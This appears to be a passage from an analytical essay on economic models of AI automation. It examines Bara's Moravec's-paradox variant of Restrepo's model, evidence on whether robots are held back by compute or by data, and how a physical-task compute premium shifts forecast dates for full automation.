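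In *Discussion*, their published response to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) expect compute to limit the automation of some tasks and capability to limit others. They also doubt that compute will keep growing as he assumes. They cite a study of computer-vision tasks that AI can already do, which found that people would remain cheaper than AI for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. They argue that if costs fall slowly enough, nobody will pay for more compute and its growth could stop.

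### Bara's split between cognitive and physical work

Marc Bara's *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) divides Restrepo's tasks into cognitive and physical sets. Cognitive tasks take a finite amount of compute to run, α_c. Physical tasks take much more, α_p, which is permanently infinite for at least some physical bottlenecks. This permanently infinite requirement is the actual change to Restrepo's model, because it drops the premise that computers will eventually be able to do everything. Bara instead presents the change as relaxing an assumption that all tasks take the same compute to automate, but Restrepo's α already differs from task to task.

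Bara's first proposition covers an economy whose compute levels off at some maximum, Q_max. Let L_p be the human labour that an efficient economy devotes to a physical bottleneck in the long run. If

α_p × L_p > Q_max

then people never entirely leave that work. The trouble is that the proposition defines L_p as greater than zero, which is already the conclusion. Its proof also relies on what happens to a bottleneck as output grows without limit, and output can't do that when both compute and the workforce are bounded. The conclusion may well be true, but it wouldn't contradict Restrepo, whose workers also stay in the most compute-hungry tasks after AI arrives.

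The theorem is sounder. It combines the two kinds of work in a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard formula in which each input earns a fixed share of income:

Y = A × X_c^(1−β) × X_p^β

Y is output, A is productivity, and X_c and X_p are the amounts of cognitive and physical work. If compute grows without limit but can never do the physical work, people do all of that work, and labour's share of income settles at β instead of falling to zero.

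That follows directly from the formula, but the constant share depends on choosing Cobb–Douglas. GATE assumes that tasks are harder to substitute for one another, with ρ at −0.65. If the two kinds of work have equal weight, physical work's share of their combined income is then

1 / (1 + (X_c / X_p)^ρ)

With a thousand times as much cognitive work as physical work, physical work's share is 99%, and it approaches 100% as compute grows. If the two kinds of work could easily substitute for each other, that share would fall to zero even though no machine could do the physical work.

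Bara's abstract says that labour keeps a positive share when compute is finite, but the theorem assumes that compute is unlimited and that physical tasks require an infinite amount of it. When compute is finite, the result doesn't depend on Moravec's paradox, because labour keeps a positive share in Restrepo's model whatever the mix of tasks if compute (Q) stops growing.

### The 92-year example

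Bara illustrates the argument with an economy that has one cognitive task and one physical task, each with a weight of one half. Replicating an hour of human work takes 10¹⁴ FLOP for the cognitive task and 10²¹ for the physical one. People supply 10⁹ hours a year. Compute starts at 10²² FLOP a year and grows by about 22% annually.

He counts a task as automated when total compute equals the compute needed to do all that human labour. This threshold is 10²³ FLOP a year for the cognitive task, which compute reaches after 11.5 years, and 10³⁰ FLOP a year for the physical task, which it reaches after 92.1 years. Labour's share of income in his table is 1 at the start, 0.5 after 11.5 years and 0 by year 100.

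In an economy that uses its resources efficiently, the last people leave cognitive work in year 11.5. It isn't worth spending any compute on physical work until year 92, because until then the same compute earns more on the cognitive task. Labour's share is still one half in year 92. Under Restrepo's formula, it falls to 17% by year 100 and doesn't drop below 1% until about year 115.

Bara's estimates of the compute needed to run a skill are less well supported than the algebra. Bara puts real-time robot tasks at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and cites Erdil's essay on Moravec's paradox, but that essay gives no figure for running a robot. It estimates the speed of the brain, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Bara also attributes part of the running compute to detailed physics simulations, which developers use mainly for training. The humanoid in *SENTINEL* runs on a graphics card slower than an H100, so it uses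 less than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. It can't do a plumber's job, and a robot that could might need far more compute, but it shows that real-time control of a body doesn't by itself require as much as Bara estimates.

His physical task requires 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a working year of 2,000 hours, within a factor of two of GATE's hardest task. This agreement is only weak evidence for his figure, since GATE's is also an adjusted estimate of the brain's compute. His two tasks differ by a factor of ten million, which is the largest gap that the ranges in his introduction allow, and the smallest is a factor of 100.

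The largest error is a wrong unit in Bara's example. His introduction gives the world's AI computing capacity as about 10²² FLOP per *second*, which matches an estimate that *GATE* cites, but the example uses 10²² FLOP per *year*. A year has about 32 million seconds, so the example starts with about 32 million times too little compute.

The workforce doesn't match either, because a billion hours a year is the work of 500,000 people, while the computing capacity is the whole world's. GATE's labour force of 3.6 billion, at 2,000 hours each, would supply 7.2 × 10¹² hours. Growth of 22% a year is also slow for compute. The physical compute in the largest training runs has recently grown 3.6-fold a year, though the world's total capacity may be growing more slowly.

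The next table corrects these inputs one at a time, keeping each earlier correction. Only the first row is Bara's result; the others are recalculations using his formula.

| Inputs | Starting compute (FLOP per year) | Compute needed for the physical task (FLOP per year) | Annual growth | Years until physical automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bara's example | 10²² | 10³⁰ | 22% | 92 |
| Capacity converted to a yearly figure | 3.2 × 10²⁹ | 10³⁰ | 22% | 6 |
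| The world's labour force | 3.2 × 10²⁹ | 7.2 × 10³³ | 22% | 50 |
| Compute triples every year | 3.2 × 10²⁹ | 7.2 × 10³³ | 200% | 9 |

The nine years in the last row shouldn't replace Bara's 92 as a forecast. With compute still tripling, the date would be between four and ten years away, depending on where the compute needed to run a robot falls in Bara's range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. All of these dates assume that somebody already knows how to build the robot.

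The cognitive task shows how much that assumption matters. With the unit corrected and the whole world's labour included, today's compute is already more than 400 times what Bara's formula requires to automate all cognitive work. People still do a great deal of that work, so if his estimate of the compute needed to run it is anywhere near right, a shortage of running compute can't be the main reason it hasn't been automated. What AI can be trained to do must matter more, and the example leaves that out.

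Bara's note shows that if machines in these models can never do some essential physical task, people can keep a substantial share of income however much compute there is. If machines can do the task but need much more compute for it, even ten million times more than for desk work, compute eventually grows enough to automate it. Predicting when robots will arrive also requires knowing when α_p stops being infinite, which depends on training, data and hardware that his model doesn't include.

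## Whether robots are short of compute or of something else

GATE, like any model that gives physical tasks a premium m, assumes that additional effective compute would be enough to make those tasks automatable. If so, a developer who used a hundred times more compute to train a robot model should get a far more capable robot, even with the same recordings and the same robot hands. Robot training now provides some evidence on this, but it is mixed.

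### What developers spend on robots

Epoch AI used papers and industry news up to July 2025 to estimate the training compute of 26 models that have controlled real robots handling objects. It concluded that the largest typically use about 1% of the compute of frontier AI models in other fields, and that "compute doesn't seem to be the blocker." The table compares four of the robot models with Grok 4, the xAI language model with the largest training run in the data.

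| Robot model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (Physical Intelligence) | April 2025 | 6.1 × 10²² | 0.01% |
| Helix (Figure AI) | February 2025 | 8.8 × 10²² | 0.02% |
| GR00T-N1.5 (NVIDIA) | June 2025 | 5.8 × 10²³ | 0.1% |
| Cosmos-Predict1, fine-tuned on robot data | June 2025 | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 0.3% |

None of the four reaches 1%, because Epoch AI's figure compares two trend lines, not individual systems. In August 2025 the robot line was at 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, higher than any robot model from that year in the data. Given the uncertainty in the robot line alone, the hundredfold gap could be anywhere from about 20-fold to 400-fold.

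Much of this compute had little to do with robots. A robot model usually starts from a model that can already interpret images and text, and Epoch AI includes all the compute used to train that earlier model if its parameters affect the robot's actions. Epoch AI estimated the robot-specific compute separately for ten models, and the highest figure was about 10²³ FLOP, for GR00T-N1.5. The estimates leave out the compute used to produce artificial training data, which can be large. NVIDIA's Cosmos video models supplied data for the earlier GR00T-N1, and the biggest of them took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about 20 times as much as GR00T-N1 itself.

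The gap affects forecasts from models of automation whatever its cause. On Epoch AI's trend lines, robot training compute has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2018 and frontier compute about 4.9-fold, so robots have stayed roughly two orders of magnitude behind. GATE compares every task's requirement with the largest training run anywhere. If robot developers keep using 1% of that compute, physical tasks will be automated as late as if m were 2, even if they need no more compute than desk work. But one expensive training run could close this lag, whereas it could not remove a higher compute requirement. Epoch AI similarly says that robots could improve quickly if whatever holds back their training eases.

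### Whether a run a hundred times larger would help

Epoch AI argues that compute isn't the obstacle, first because many of the strongest robotics systems come from laboratories that also train much larger models. These laboratories could presumably use more compute on robots if they thought it would work. This reasoning is reasonable for Google DeepMind and NVIDIA but weaker for Physical Intelligence and Figure AI, which have no frontier models in the data.

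The low training compute of robot models could mean that they lack data, or that nobody has yet tried using more compute. According to Epoch AI's figures, GPT-2 used 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP in February 2019, about a fifth as much as the largest run listed at the time, which was for an image classifier. Fifteen months later, GPT-3 used 160 times as much compute as GPT-2 and was much better, so GPT-2's relatively low compute was not evidence that language models had little use for more.

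Language developers had the text of the web waiting for them, though. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the usual approximation for the compute of a training run:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the amount of data. The survey cites work on language models in which the two should grow in equal proportion, so a run a hundred times larger calls for ten times the data. In a study of self-driving based on 500,000 hours of driving, the best model size grew 1.5 times as fast as the data, which would mean about six times the data. A robot developer with no new recordings can only spend the extra compute on a bigger model or on going over the old recordings again.

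Epoch AI's conclusion that data is the scarce input relies on private correspondence with robotics experts and on public commentary, including a conference talk that compared public robot datasets with the text used to train GPT-2. The experts may well be right, but their opinion doesn't show what a larger training run would do.

The closest thing to an experiment is *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez et al., 2026), which held the data fixed and varied the compute from 2 × 10¹⁹ to 9.5 × 10²² FLOP, with models of 22 million to 8 billion parameters. The data came from 23 public collections covering 12 types of robot, with 6,692 hours of recorded actions. Each model was a world model, which predicts how a scene will change if the robot makes a given movement. To plan, the robot uses the model to simulate many sequences of movements and chooses the one that ends closest to a picture of the goal.

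Zholus and colleagues found that prediction error followed

L(C) = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

E is the error that remains however much compute the developer uses. For recordings from a real robot in unfamiliar scenes, E was 0.218, A was 7.96 × 10⁻¹⁹, α was 1.91 and γ was 0.02308. This curve, fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters, predicted the errors of the 4-billion and 8-billion models to within about 0.0006. An ordinary power law, with an exponent of −0.151 and a floor of 0.182, was off by about 0.002.

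Extending the curves a hundredfold past the largest run, from 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP, gives a rough estimate of how much additional compute would help. The better-fitting curve falls from about 0.223 to 0.218, an improvement of 2%, while the ordinary power law falls from 0.219 to 0.200, or 8%. Zholus and colleagues say their fits are already close to data saturation because they trained on the same recordings several times. They expect further progress to need more, and more varied, recordings.

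This is decent evidence against the premise, but two further results from the same study complicate it. The floor depends partly on the training method. It fell when Zholus and colleagues changed the last phase of training so that the models practised predicting ten steps ahead instead of two, and used sharper images. Effective compute can't represent that kind of progress, because it treats a better algorithm as a multiple of C, and no multiple of C gets the error below E.

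The other complication is that small differences in prediction error corresponded to large differences in what the robot could do. The table shows roughly how much compute it took for each ability to appear in simulation.

| Simulated task | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a given position | 10²⁰ |
| Do so while holding an object | 3 × 10²⁰ |
| Reach around a kitchen appliance | 10²¹, levelling off near 10²² |
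| Push an object towards a target | 10²² |

This closely resembles the sequence of tasks in GATE. Increasing compute over two orders of magnitude, with no new data, produced new physical abilities one after another. But the tasks tested are far easier than plumbing, and a push counted as a success if the object moved towards its target at all. The result in the third row also depended on the improved training method. With the old method, larger models were often no better than smaller ones at getting around the appliance, and a 300-million-parameter model beat a billion-parameter one.

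On a real arm, the largest model succeeded in 67% of attempts to grasp an object, 50% of attempts to lift one, and 27% of attempts to pick one up and place it elsewhere. The rates for a model half its size were 60%, 30% and 21%. Zholus and colleagues also ran π0.5 for reference, which takes written instructions instead of a picture. It succeeded at 53% of the pick-and-place attempts but at none of the lifts, possibly because the word "lift" is rare in the data used to tune it. If so, a larger training run on the same recordings would not fill that gap in the data.

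Their 9.5 × 10²² FLOP is about the same as the largest robot-specific run that Epoch AI had found a year earlier. Companies with private data have probably gone further, but they tend to advertise hours of recordings rather than compute. Generalist AI announced its GEN-1 model in April 2026 with more than 500,000 hours, but doesn't give its training compute. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reports over 100,000 hours from handheld devices. Dyna Robotics (2026) claims over a million hours for its DYNA-2 model, about 150 times the recorded action in the public collections. These totals suggest that developers see data as the thing to accumulate, though more data also makes a larger run worthwhile.

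### What the scaling studies vary

Training a model on one pass through ten times as much data takes ten times as much compute. A study that adds data without holding compute fixed therefore can't show which of the two improved the robot. *Physical AI* lists other assumptions behind using such studies to plan a budget, all of them doubtful for robots. The planner has to assume that any hour of recordings teaches a model as much as any other hour, that developers pay for nothing except compute, and that the model with the lower prediction error is the better one.

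According to *Teach and Grow* (2026), Sartor and Thompson's 2024 meta-analysis of robot-learning studies found that performance improves roughly as a power law in data, model size and compute. This is consistent with robots being short of any of the three. Lin and colleagues (2024) studied the role of data in imitation learning, in which a robot learns to copy recorded demonstrations, and tested real robots in unfamiliar places with unfamiliar objects. *The Curse of Precision* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that performance in these tests followed a power law in the number of training environments and objects, and that variety mattered far more than extra demonstrations in the same setting. Total hours of data are therefore hard to compare, because a thousand hours in one kitchen are worth much less than an hour in each of a thousand kitchens.

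Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, a blog post from November 2025, describes models of up to 7 billion parameters and 270,000 hours of recordings. Models with a billion parameters stopped improving as the data accumulated, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. For the larger models, the error in predicting the next action followed a power law in the amount of data, but the post doesn't give the exponent, so readers can't work out how much data a task would need. More data also raised success rates on real robots. The highest rates, up to 99%, came from combining all the general data with over 550 hours of practice on the specific tasks.

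The post connects the stalled smaller models to Moravec's paradox. Language researchers had seen a similar stall in models with about 10 million parameters, a hundredth of the size of the stalled robot models, and Generalist AI suggests that physical skill may have a higher compute threshold. This is probably the closest a robot developer has come to measuring something like m. But the size at which a model stalls depends on how much data it is trained on, and the two experiments weren't matched on that or much else. The post also compares robots with text in general, whereas m compares the hardest physical task with the hardest cognitive one.

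A heading in the same post reads "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". This makes more sense as a claim about supply than as a literal statement, because more data reduced the error in all 16 groups of tasks the post reports. The company was collecting 10,000 hours of data a week, and its total nearly doubled in the five months before GEN-1.

Dyna Robotics trained the same model on four amounts of first-person video of people. After some further training on robots, it scored 20% across 14 tasks with 1,000 hours of video, 28% with 10,000, 45% with 100,000 and 53% with a million, according to the newsletter article *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*. The company says there is no plateau. The score rose by an average of 11 points for each tenfold increase in video, and at that rate reaching 99% would take more than ten billion hours. Individual tasks can behave quite differently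 from the average, however. The score for turning a key in a lockbox stayed at 0% up to 100,000 hours and then jumped to 90% at a million.

*EgoScale* (2026) also varied the amount of human video and found that prediction error fell almost perfectly linearly with the logarithm of the amount of data. Performance on real robots improved too. But task success won't necessarily follow the same trend as prediction error. Xu and colleagues found that the error in a robot's predicted actions didn't reliably indicate whether it completed the task, and they report that Lin and colleagues found the same.

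The study by Xu and colleagues separates the effects of data and compute better than the others. They trained a simulated arm to put a square peg in a square hole and varied the number of demonstrations, mostly between 200 and 2,000. Each run took about 20 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, whatever the amount of data, so compute barely changed. The failure rate fell as a power of the number of demonstrations. With 10 millimetres of clearance the exponent was −0.72, so ten times as many demonstrations cut failures by about 80%. With 4 millimetres it was −0.19, and the same increase cut failures by 35%.

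They then asked how many demonstrations, N, a given success rate requires at clearance p:

log N = k / (p − c) + n

The constants k and n depend on the task and the target success rate. The number of demonstrations required becomes infinite as the clearance shrinks to c, which was 2.35 millimetres for the peg. For 90% success, k was 28.62 and n was 7.42. These values agree with the reported failure rates only if the logarithm is in base 2. In that case, a 10-millimetre clearance needs about 2,300 demonstrations and a 4-millimetre one needs about 28 million, an extrapolation far beyond the training data. Assembly work often requires clearances under a millimetre. Factory robots have long achieved these through careful programming, without demonstrations, so the limit is specific to this way of learning.

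One of their tasks, rolling a ball to a target, shows that data isn't always enough either. With a small network, more demonstrations made no predictable difference, and the power law appeared only when they enlarged the network.

| Study | What it varied | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Environments, objects and demonstrations | Scores on real robots |
| Generalist AI (GEN-0) | Data and model size | Mostly prediction error, with some success rates on real robots |
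| Xu and colleagues | Demonstrations and precision, with compute nearly constant | Success rates in simulation |
| *EgoScale* | Human video | Prediction error, with tests on real robots |
| Dyna Robotics (DYNA-2) | Human video | Prediction error and task scores |
| Zholus and colleagues | Compute and model size, with data fixed | Prediction error, simulated tasks and success rates on a real robot |

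### Getting by with fewer robot recordings

If developers can use compute to make up for missing robot data, the premise still holds in a modified form. Simulation is the most direct way to generate that data. Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained a single controller on about 1,000 simulated bodies, including humanoids and machines with four and six legs, that then worked on real robots without further training. It also worked when they restricted some of the joints. This result is for walking, which depends mostly on the robot's own body and the ground. A simulator for washing up would also have to model the sponge, the grease and the water accurately.

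Video pretraining mostly replaces recordings of robots with recordings of people. Generalist AI trained the base model of GEN-1 entirely on data from people wearing recording devices, then gave it about an hour of robot data for each task. It reports an average success rate of 99%, compared with 64% for GEN-0 and 19% for a model without the pretraining. The averages appear to cover three tasks: servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones. GEN-1 had more data, more compute and better algorithms than GEN-0, so the improvement doesn't show which of these robots had lacked. But GEN-1 needed only about an hour of robot data per task, which is impressive and suggests that the scarce input may be recorded human activity. This is much cheaper to collect than recorded robot activity, but it still takes people's time, which more chips don't supply.

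Learned world models, such as the one in *RoboJEPA*, can extract more from the data that developers already have. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) describes another, DreamZero, which predicts video and movements together and adapted to a new robot body with 30 minutes of unstructured practice. *LDA-1B* (2026) reports a 10% gain from adding low-quality recordings, which developers normally discard because a robot that copies them learns bad habits. A model that predicts consequences can still learn from a clumsy movement, such as knocking over a cup, because the physical result is the same whether or not the movement was intended.

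*Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), by Physical Intelligence, gives a reason to doubt that the enormous compute already spent on language and images will carry over to robots. The company took a set of household challenges that Benjie Holson had proposed in a blog post, such as using a key and washing a greasy pan, and trained its latest robot model on each one, usually with under nine hours of new data. The robot succeeded 52% of the time on average. A standard vision-language model that the company fine-tuned for comparison never succeeded, and got 9% of the way through the tasks on average, against 72% for the robot model. It lacked the robot model's earlier training on robot data. Physical Intelligence concludes that Moravec's paradox may really be about sparse data, because people don't write down how to move an arm when scrubbing a pan and couldn't do so if they tried.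 This differs from Erdil's evolutionary account, in which the brain has better algorithms for such skills, but both could be true. The post doesn't compare vision-language models of different sizes, so a much larger one might have done better.

### What training leaves unchanged

The robot could not have completed two of the hardest challenges in the same set, whatever its training. Its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, so it couldn't turn the shirt the right way out, and it couldn't peel an orange without a metal tool. Physical Intelligence expects to fix the sleeve problem by revising the hardware.

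If a robot can't do a job on its own but a person operating it by remote control can, its hands are good enough and it lacks skill. This test slightly underrates the hardware, because the operator has to work with delays and poor visibility and often can't feel what the robot touches.

Missing senses are a subtler problem, because a robot can sometimes make up for them. When Xu and colleagues removed the camera on the simulated robot's wrist, the smallest clearance it could learn rose from 2.35 to 3.85 millimetres. Cleaner demonstrations lowered it to 1.27. The limit depended on both the sensors and the quality of the data, and more demonstrations of the same kind wouldn't have changed it. The same presumably applies to touch. A robot without a force sensor may be able to see that a pipe joint is tight, but if the joint is behind a wall, the robot gets no information about its tightness to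 learn from.

Batteries are a simpler case. Better control might waste less energy, but it can't add capacity, and a robot that has to recharge every few hours needs a spare to cover a shift. In Davidson's terms, batteries are equipment, which people buy rather than train.

Reliability depends partly on training. GEN-1 packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row without help, but Generalist AI says that its success rate on other tasks it tried was below 99%, and that some would need a rate above 99% to be useful. Long jobs require higher reliability at each step. If a repair has 50 steps and the robot gets each one right 99% of the time, with no chance to correct a mistake, it finishes about 60% of repairs. At 99.9% a step, it finishes about 95%. More training could plausibly close that gap, but motors and cables would still wear out.

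### Writing a shortage of data as compute

*GATE* acknowledges that it leaves out the availability and quality of data. A modeller who wants to keep its structure might express a data shortage as extra compute, by estimating how much larger a training run would have to be to make up for the shortage. This works if the shortage is mild.

A common scaling formula for language models has one term for the size of the model and one for the data. With both exponents set to 0.3, close to the values that researchers have fitted for language, it is

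error = E + A / P^0.3 + B / D^0.3

A developer with plenty of data reaches a target error most cheaply when the last two terms are equal. Suppose that only a fraction r of that ideal amount of data exists. The data term is then larger, so the model has to be bigger to compensate, and the compute needed, as a multiple of the ideal run, is

r × (2 − r^(−0.3))^(−1/0.3)

| Data available, as a share of the ideal | Compute needed, relative to the ideal run | Equivalent premium m |
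|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 0 |
| A half | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| A quarter | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| An eighth | 100 | 2.0 |
| A tenth | 6 million | 6.7 |
| An eleventh | No amount is enough | None |

With a quarter of the data, the developer needs about three times the compute, which a premium of 0.4 describes well. With a tenth, the premium is 6.7, which corresponds to a model tens of millions of times larger than the ideal one. With an eleventh, the data term alone exceeds the developer's target error, so no model is large enough. The exact threshold depends on the exponents, and training on the same data several times would help somewhat, but every formula of this form has such a threshold. The floor that Zholus and colleagues found suggests that robots trained on public data may be near one.

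The premium also falls as data accumulates, even with no new chips. In the table, doubling the data from an eighth to a quarter of the ideal reduces m from 2.0 to 0.4, and Generalist AI nearly doubled its recordings in five months. At that pace, a modeller who measured a premium of 2 for plumbing and treated it as fixed would be wrong by a factor of about 36 within half a year. Keeping data as a separate input avoids this error.

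Translating a task's difficulty into compute doesn't account for hardware. A narrower gripper would let Physical Intelligence's robot reach into a sleeve with the same training run, so the difficulty of that task can't be expressed as a number of FLOP.

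## How far the choice moves the date of full automation

If the hardest physical task needs m orders of magnitude more training compute than the hardest cognitive one, AI that can do it arrives later by

delay in years = m / g

where g is the growth of effective compute in orders of magnitude per year. Neither T nor the size of today's largest run appears in the rule, so a modeller could misjudge the compute that desk work needs by a factor of a million and still get the delay right. But g has to be the growth rate *during* the delay, in the years after AI can do the last cognitive task. Those years may be a decade away, and today's growth rate may be a poor guide to them.

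### A calendar from GATE's defaults

*GATE* calculates growth from investment and research, so it has no fixed g, and a constant rate gives an illustration rather than the model's forecast. If physical compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, together they add 1.18 orders of magnitude a year. GATE's largest run at the start of 2025 is 10.8 orders of magnitude short of the default T of 10^36.5, so closing the gap at that rate takes 9.2 years, until early 2034. A premium of 3 orders of magnitude above T adds about two and a half years.

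If growth falls to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year from 2030, effective compute still doubles every year. The largest run will have covered 5.9 of the 10.8 orders of magnitude by 2030, and the remaining 4.9 will take another sixteen years. The premium adds ten years to that.

| Growth (orders of magnitude a year) | Physical premium | AI can do all cognitive tasks | AI can do all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
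| 1.18 throughout | None | 2034 | 2034 |
| 1.18 throughout | 3, above T | 2034 | 2036 |
| 1.18 throughout | 3, taken out of T | 2031 | 2034 |
| 1.18, then 0.3 from 2030 | None | 2046 | 2046 |
| 1.18, then 0.3 from 2030 | 3, above T | 2046 | 2056 |
| 1.18, then 0.3 from 2030 | 3, taken out of T | 2036 | 2046 |

Taking the premium out of T leaves full automation in 2034 or 2046 regardless of m, and a larger premium only makes the automation of desk work finish earlier. Two people could agree that physical work will be automated ten years after desk work and still disagree by a decade about when both will be automated.

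If robot developers keep using about 1% of frontier compute, that would delay full automation by another 1.7 years at the faster rate and 6.7 years at the slower one.

### How fast effective compute grows

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models since 2020 at fivefold a year, compared with 3.6-fold in Crox's 2025 review. The newer figure moves T from mid-2035 to early 2034 and shortens the delay for a premium of 3 from 2.9 years to 2.6. Across Epoch AI's 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold, the delay changes by only a few months.

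Estimates of algorithmic progress vary far more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold a year from the falling price of using open models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware, though this measures the cost of running models, not training them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models and benchmarks on one scale, finds rates higher than earlier work but broadly consistent with it. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds only about 1.6-fold when it holds data and model size fixed. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds 16-fold to 60-fold by drawing a line through the most compute-efficient models of 2023 to 2025.

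| Physical compute, per year | Algorithms, per year | Largest run reaches T | Delay for a premium of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 16× | 2030 | 1.6 years |
| 5× | 3× | 2034 | 2.6 years |
| 5× | 1.6× | 2036 | 3.3 years |
| 2.5× | 3× | 2037 | 3.4 years |
| 1.49× | 1.6× | 2053 | 8.0 years |

MIRI's rate measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of ability falls. It is probably the wrong rate for the first robot plumber, because there would be no earlier robot plumber to match.

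The two slower rates for physical compute in the table come from the same dashboard. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. The leading laboratories' compute has grown faster than that because they have taken a growing share of the chips, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that they may hold a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend more directly on total production. The 1.49-fold rate is the annual improvement in chip performance per dollar, and physical compute would grow at this rate if spending stopped growing.

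Most of the fivefold growth comes from spending. Epoch AI estimates that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, and 3.5 times 1.49 is 5.2. If those trends continue, the run that reaches T in early 2034 performs about 10^32.1 physical FLOP. If hardware prices start from GATE's 2025 figure, the chips needed to finish that run within a year would cost about $3 trillion. The run that meets a premium of 3 in late 2036 would need about $74 trillion of chips, two thirds of GATE's initial world output. It's hard to imagine anyone paying for that run, so the delay would probably be longer than two and a half years even if m = 3 is exactly right.

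Another limit could slow the growth of training compute sooner. According to Epoch AI, developers have lengthened frontier training runs by a factor of about 1.4 a year, but runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. On the current trend, runs will reach that length around 2027. If they stop getting longer and nothing makes up the difference, training compute will grow 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold.

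Algorithmic progress might slow at the same time. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reports that new methods save more compute the larger the model is. Erdil (2025) similarly argues in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* that the important innovations seem to work only at large scale, and that developers need a lot of computing power to find them. If so, a modeller who slows one growth rate shouldn't leave the other at threefold. The rate of 0.3 in the slow calendar is roughly what flat spending gives if algorithms improve by a third each year.

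### What automated desk work does to the delay

The most obvious objection to a long delay is that AI able to do all desk work could also do AI research, and a constant g leaves this out. If such AI doubled the growth rate of effective compute, robots would catch up in half the time.

How much room there is for this depends on how much better algorithms can get. GATE slows their progress as they approach a ceiling, by default 10,000 times the efficiency of 2025. If research would otherwise bring threefold gains a year, efficiency after t years is

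S = 10^(4 × (1 − e^(−0.119t)))

With physical compute still growing fivefold, the largest run now reaches T in 2036 instead of 2034, and it reaches a premium of 3 above T at the end of 2039. The premium now adds a delay of 3.7 years instead of 2.6, because the largest run has to cover it in the years when better algorithms contribute least.

If desk work needs 10^33.5 and physical work needs T, AI can do all desk work in late 2032 and everything in early 2036, three and a half years later. If AI researchers found every remaining algorithmic improvement in a single day once desk work was automated, the delay would shrink only to two years, because physical compute doesn't reach the necessary 10^32.5 FLOP until late 2034. This result depends heavily on the ceiling on algorithmic improvement, which can be anything from 50 to 10⁸ in GATE. At 10⁸, finding every improvement in a day would remove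 the delay altogether.

Erdil doubts such a burst will happen. He thinks automating an AI researcher's job is about as hard as automating remote work in general, and that the need for experiments and data would soon limit the automated researchers. He gives about a 10% chance that, for at least a few months in the decade from 2025, algorithmic progress runs ten times faster while the world's stock of compute no more than doubles. He finds a broader acceleration more plausible, in which AI does much of the economy's work and the extra output pays for chips and data. But that acceleration needs factories and power stations as well as researchers, so physical work that is not yet automated would slow it and delay the automation of that work.

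Davidson's formula for how far output can rise before then ignores limits on capital. With the stock of capital fixed and a share p of tasks left to people, GATE's production function gives a lower ceiling. If the displaced workers stay idle, output rises by at most a factor of

(1 / p)^((1 − α) / |ρ|)

where α is capital's exponent in the production function, 0.35 by default. With ρ at −0.65 the whole exponent is exactly 1, so with a third of tasks left, output triples. If the displaced workers all move into the remaining tasks, that multiplies output by a further 3^0.65, and the total is about sixfold.

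The right value of p is uncertain. Erdil cites a 2020 study by Dingel and Neiman in which jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of US wages, so the other 54% goes to jobs that they can't. That 54% is a useful high value for the share of physical work, since it also includes plenty of talking to people in person.

| Share of tasks left | Output if displaced workers stay idle | Output if they move | Delay saved at 0.3 orders of magnitude a year |
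|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5× | 14× | 3.8 years |
| 33% | 3× | 6× | 2.6 years |
| 54% | 1.9× | 2.8× | 1.5 years |

The last column assumes that workers move and that compute spending stays at the same share of output. An economy six times larger then buys six times as much compute, an increase of 0.8 orders of magnitude, which shortens a ten-year delay by 2.6 years. At a growth rate of 1.18 orders of magnitude a year, the same increase saves only eight months. The gain happens only once unless something else keeps output growing. Capital could do that for a while. If it grew in proportion to output, the sixfold increase would become sixteenfold.

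GATE itself produces a much stronger feedback. With the default settings, AI investment immediately takes 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year. Epoch AI calls this unrealistic in its introduction to *GATE* and links it to the assumption that AI can replace people at every task without a body, when in practice it would probably need equipment such as robots. Investors in the model spend as if software alone could do physical work, and the resulting boom brings full automation closer. GATE's own dates are therefore a poor baseline for adding a physical premium.

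### Money, energy and the size of a run

All these calculations so far let the largest run keep growing until it is big enough. It may not be able to. GATE's ceiling for hardware is 10²³ FLOP a year per dollar, which is 100,000 times better than in 2025. With hardware and algorithms both at their ceilings, a year-long run costs:

| Premium above T | Physical FLOP needed | Cost of hardware | Energy, relative to the world's current annual use |
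|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^32.5 | $3 billion | 0.01% |
| 3 | 10^35.5 | $3 trillion | 13% |
| 5 | 10^37.5 | $300 trillion | 13 times |

World output is about $110 trillion a year. If the world would spend at most 1% of that on the hardware for one training run, the largest premium it could afford is about 2.5, and at 10% it is 3.5. For larger premiums, m / g still gives a date, but the run would never happen because the hardware would cost too much.

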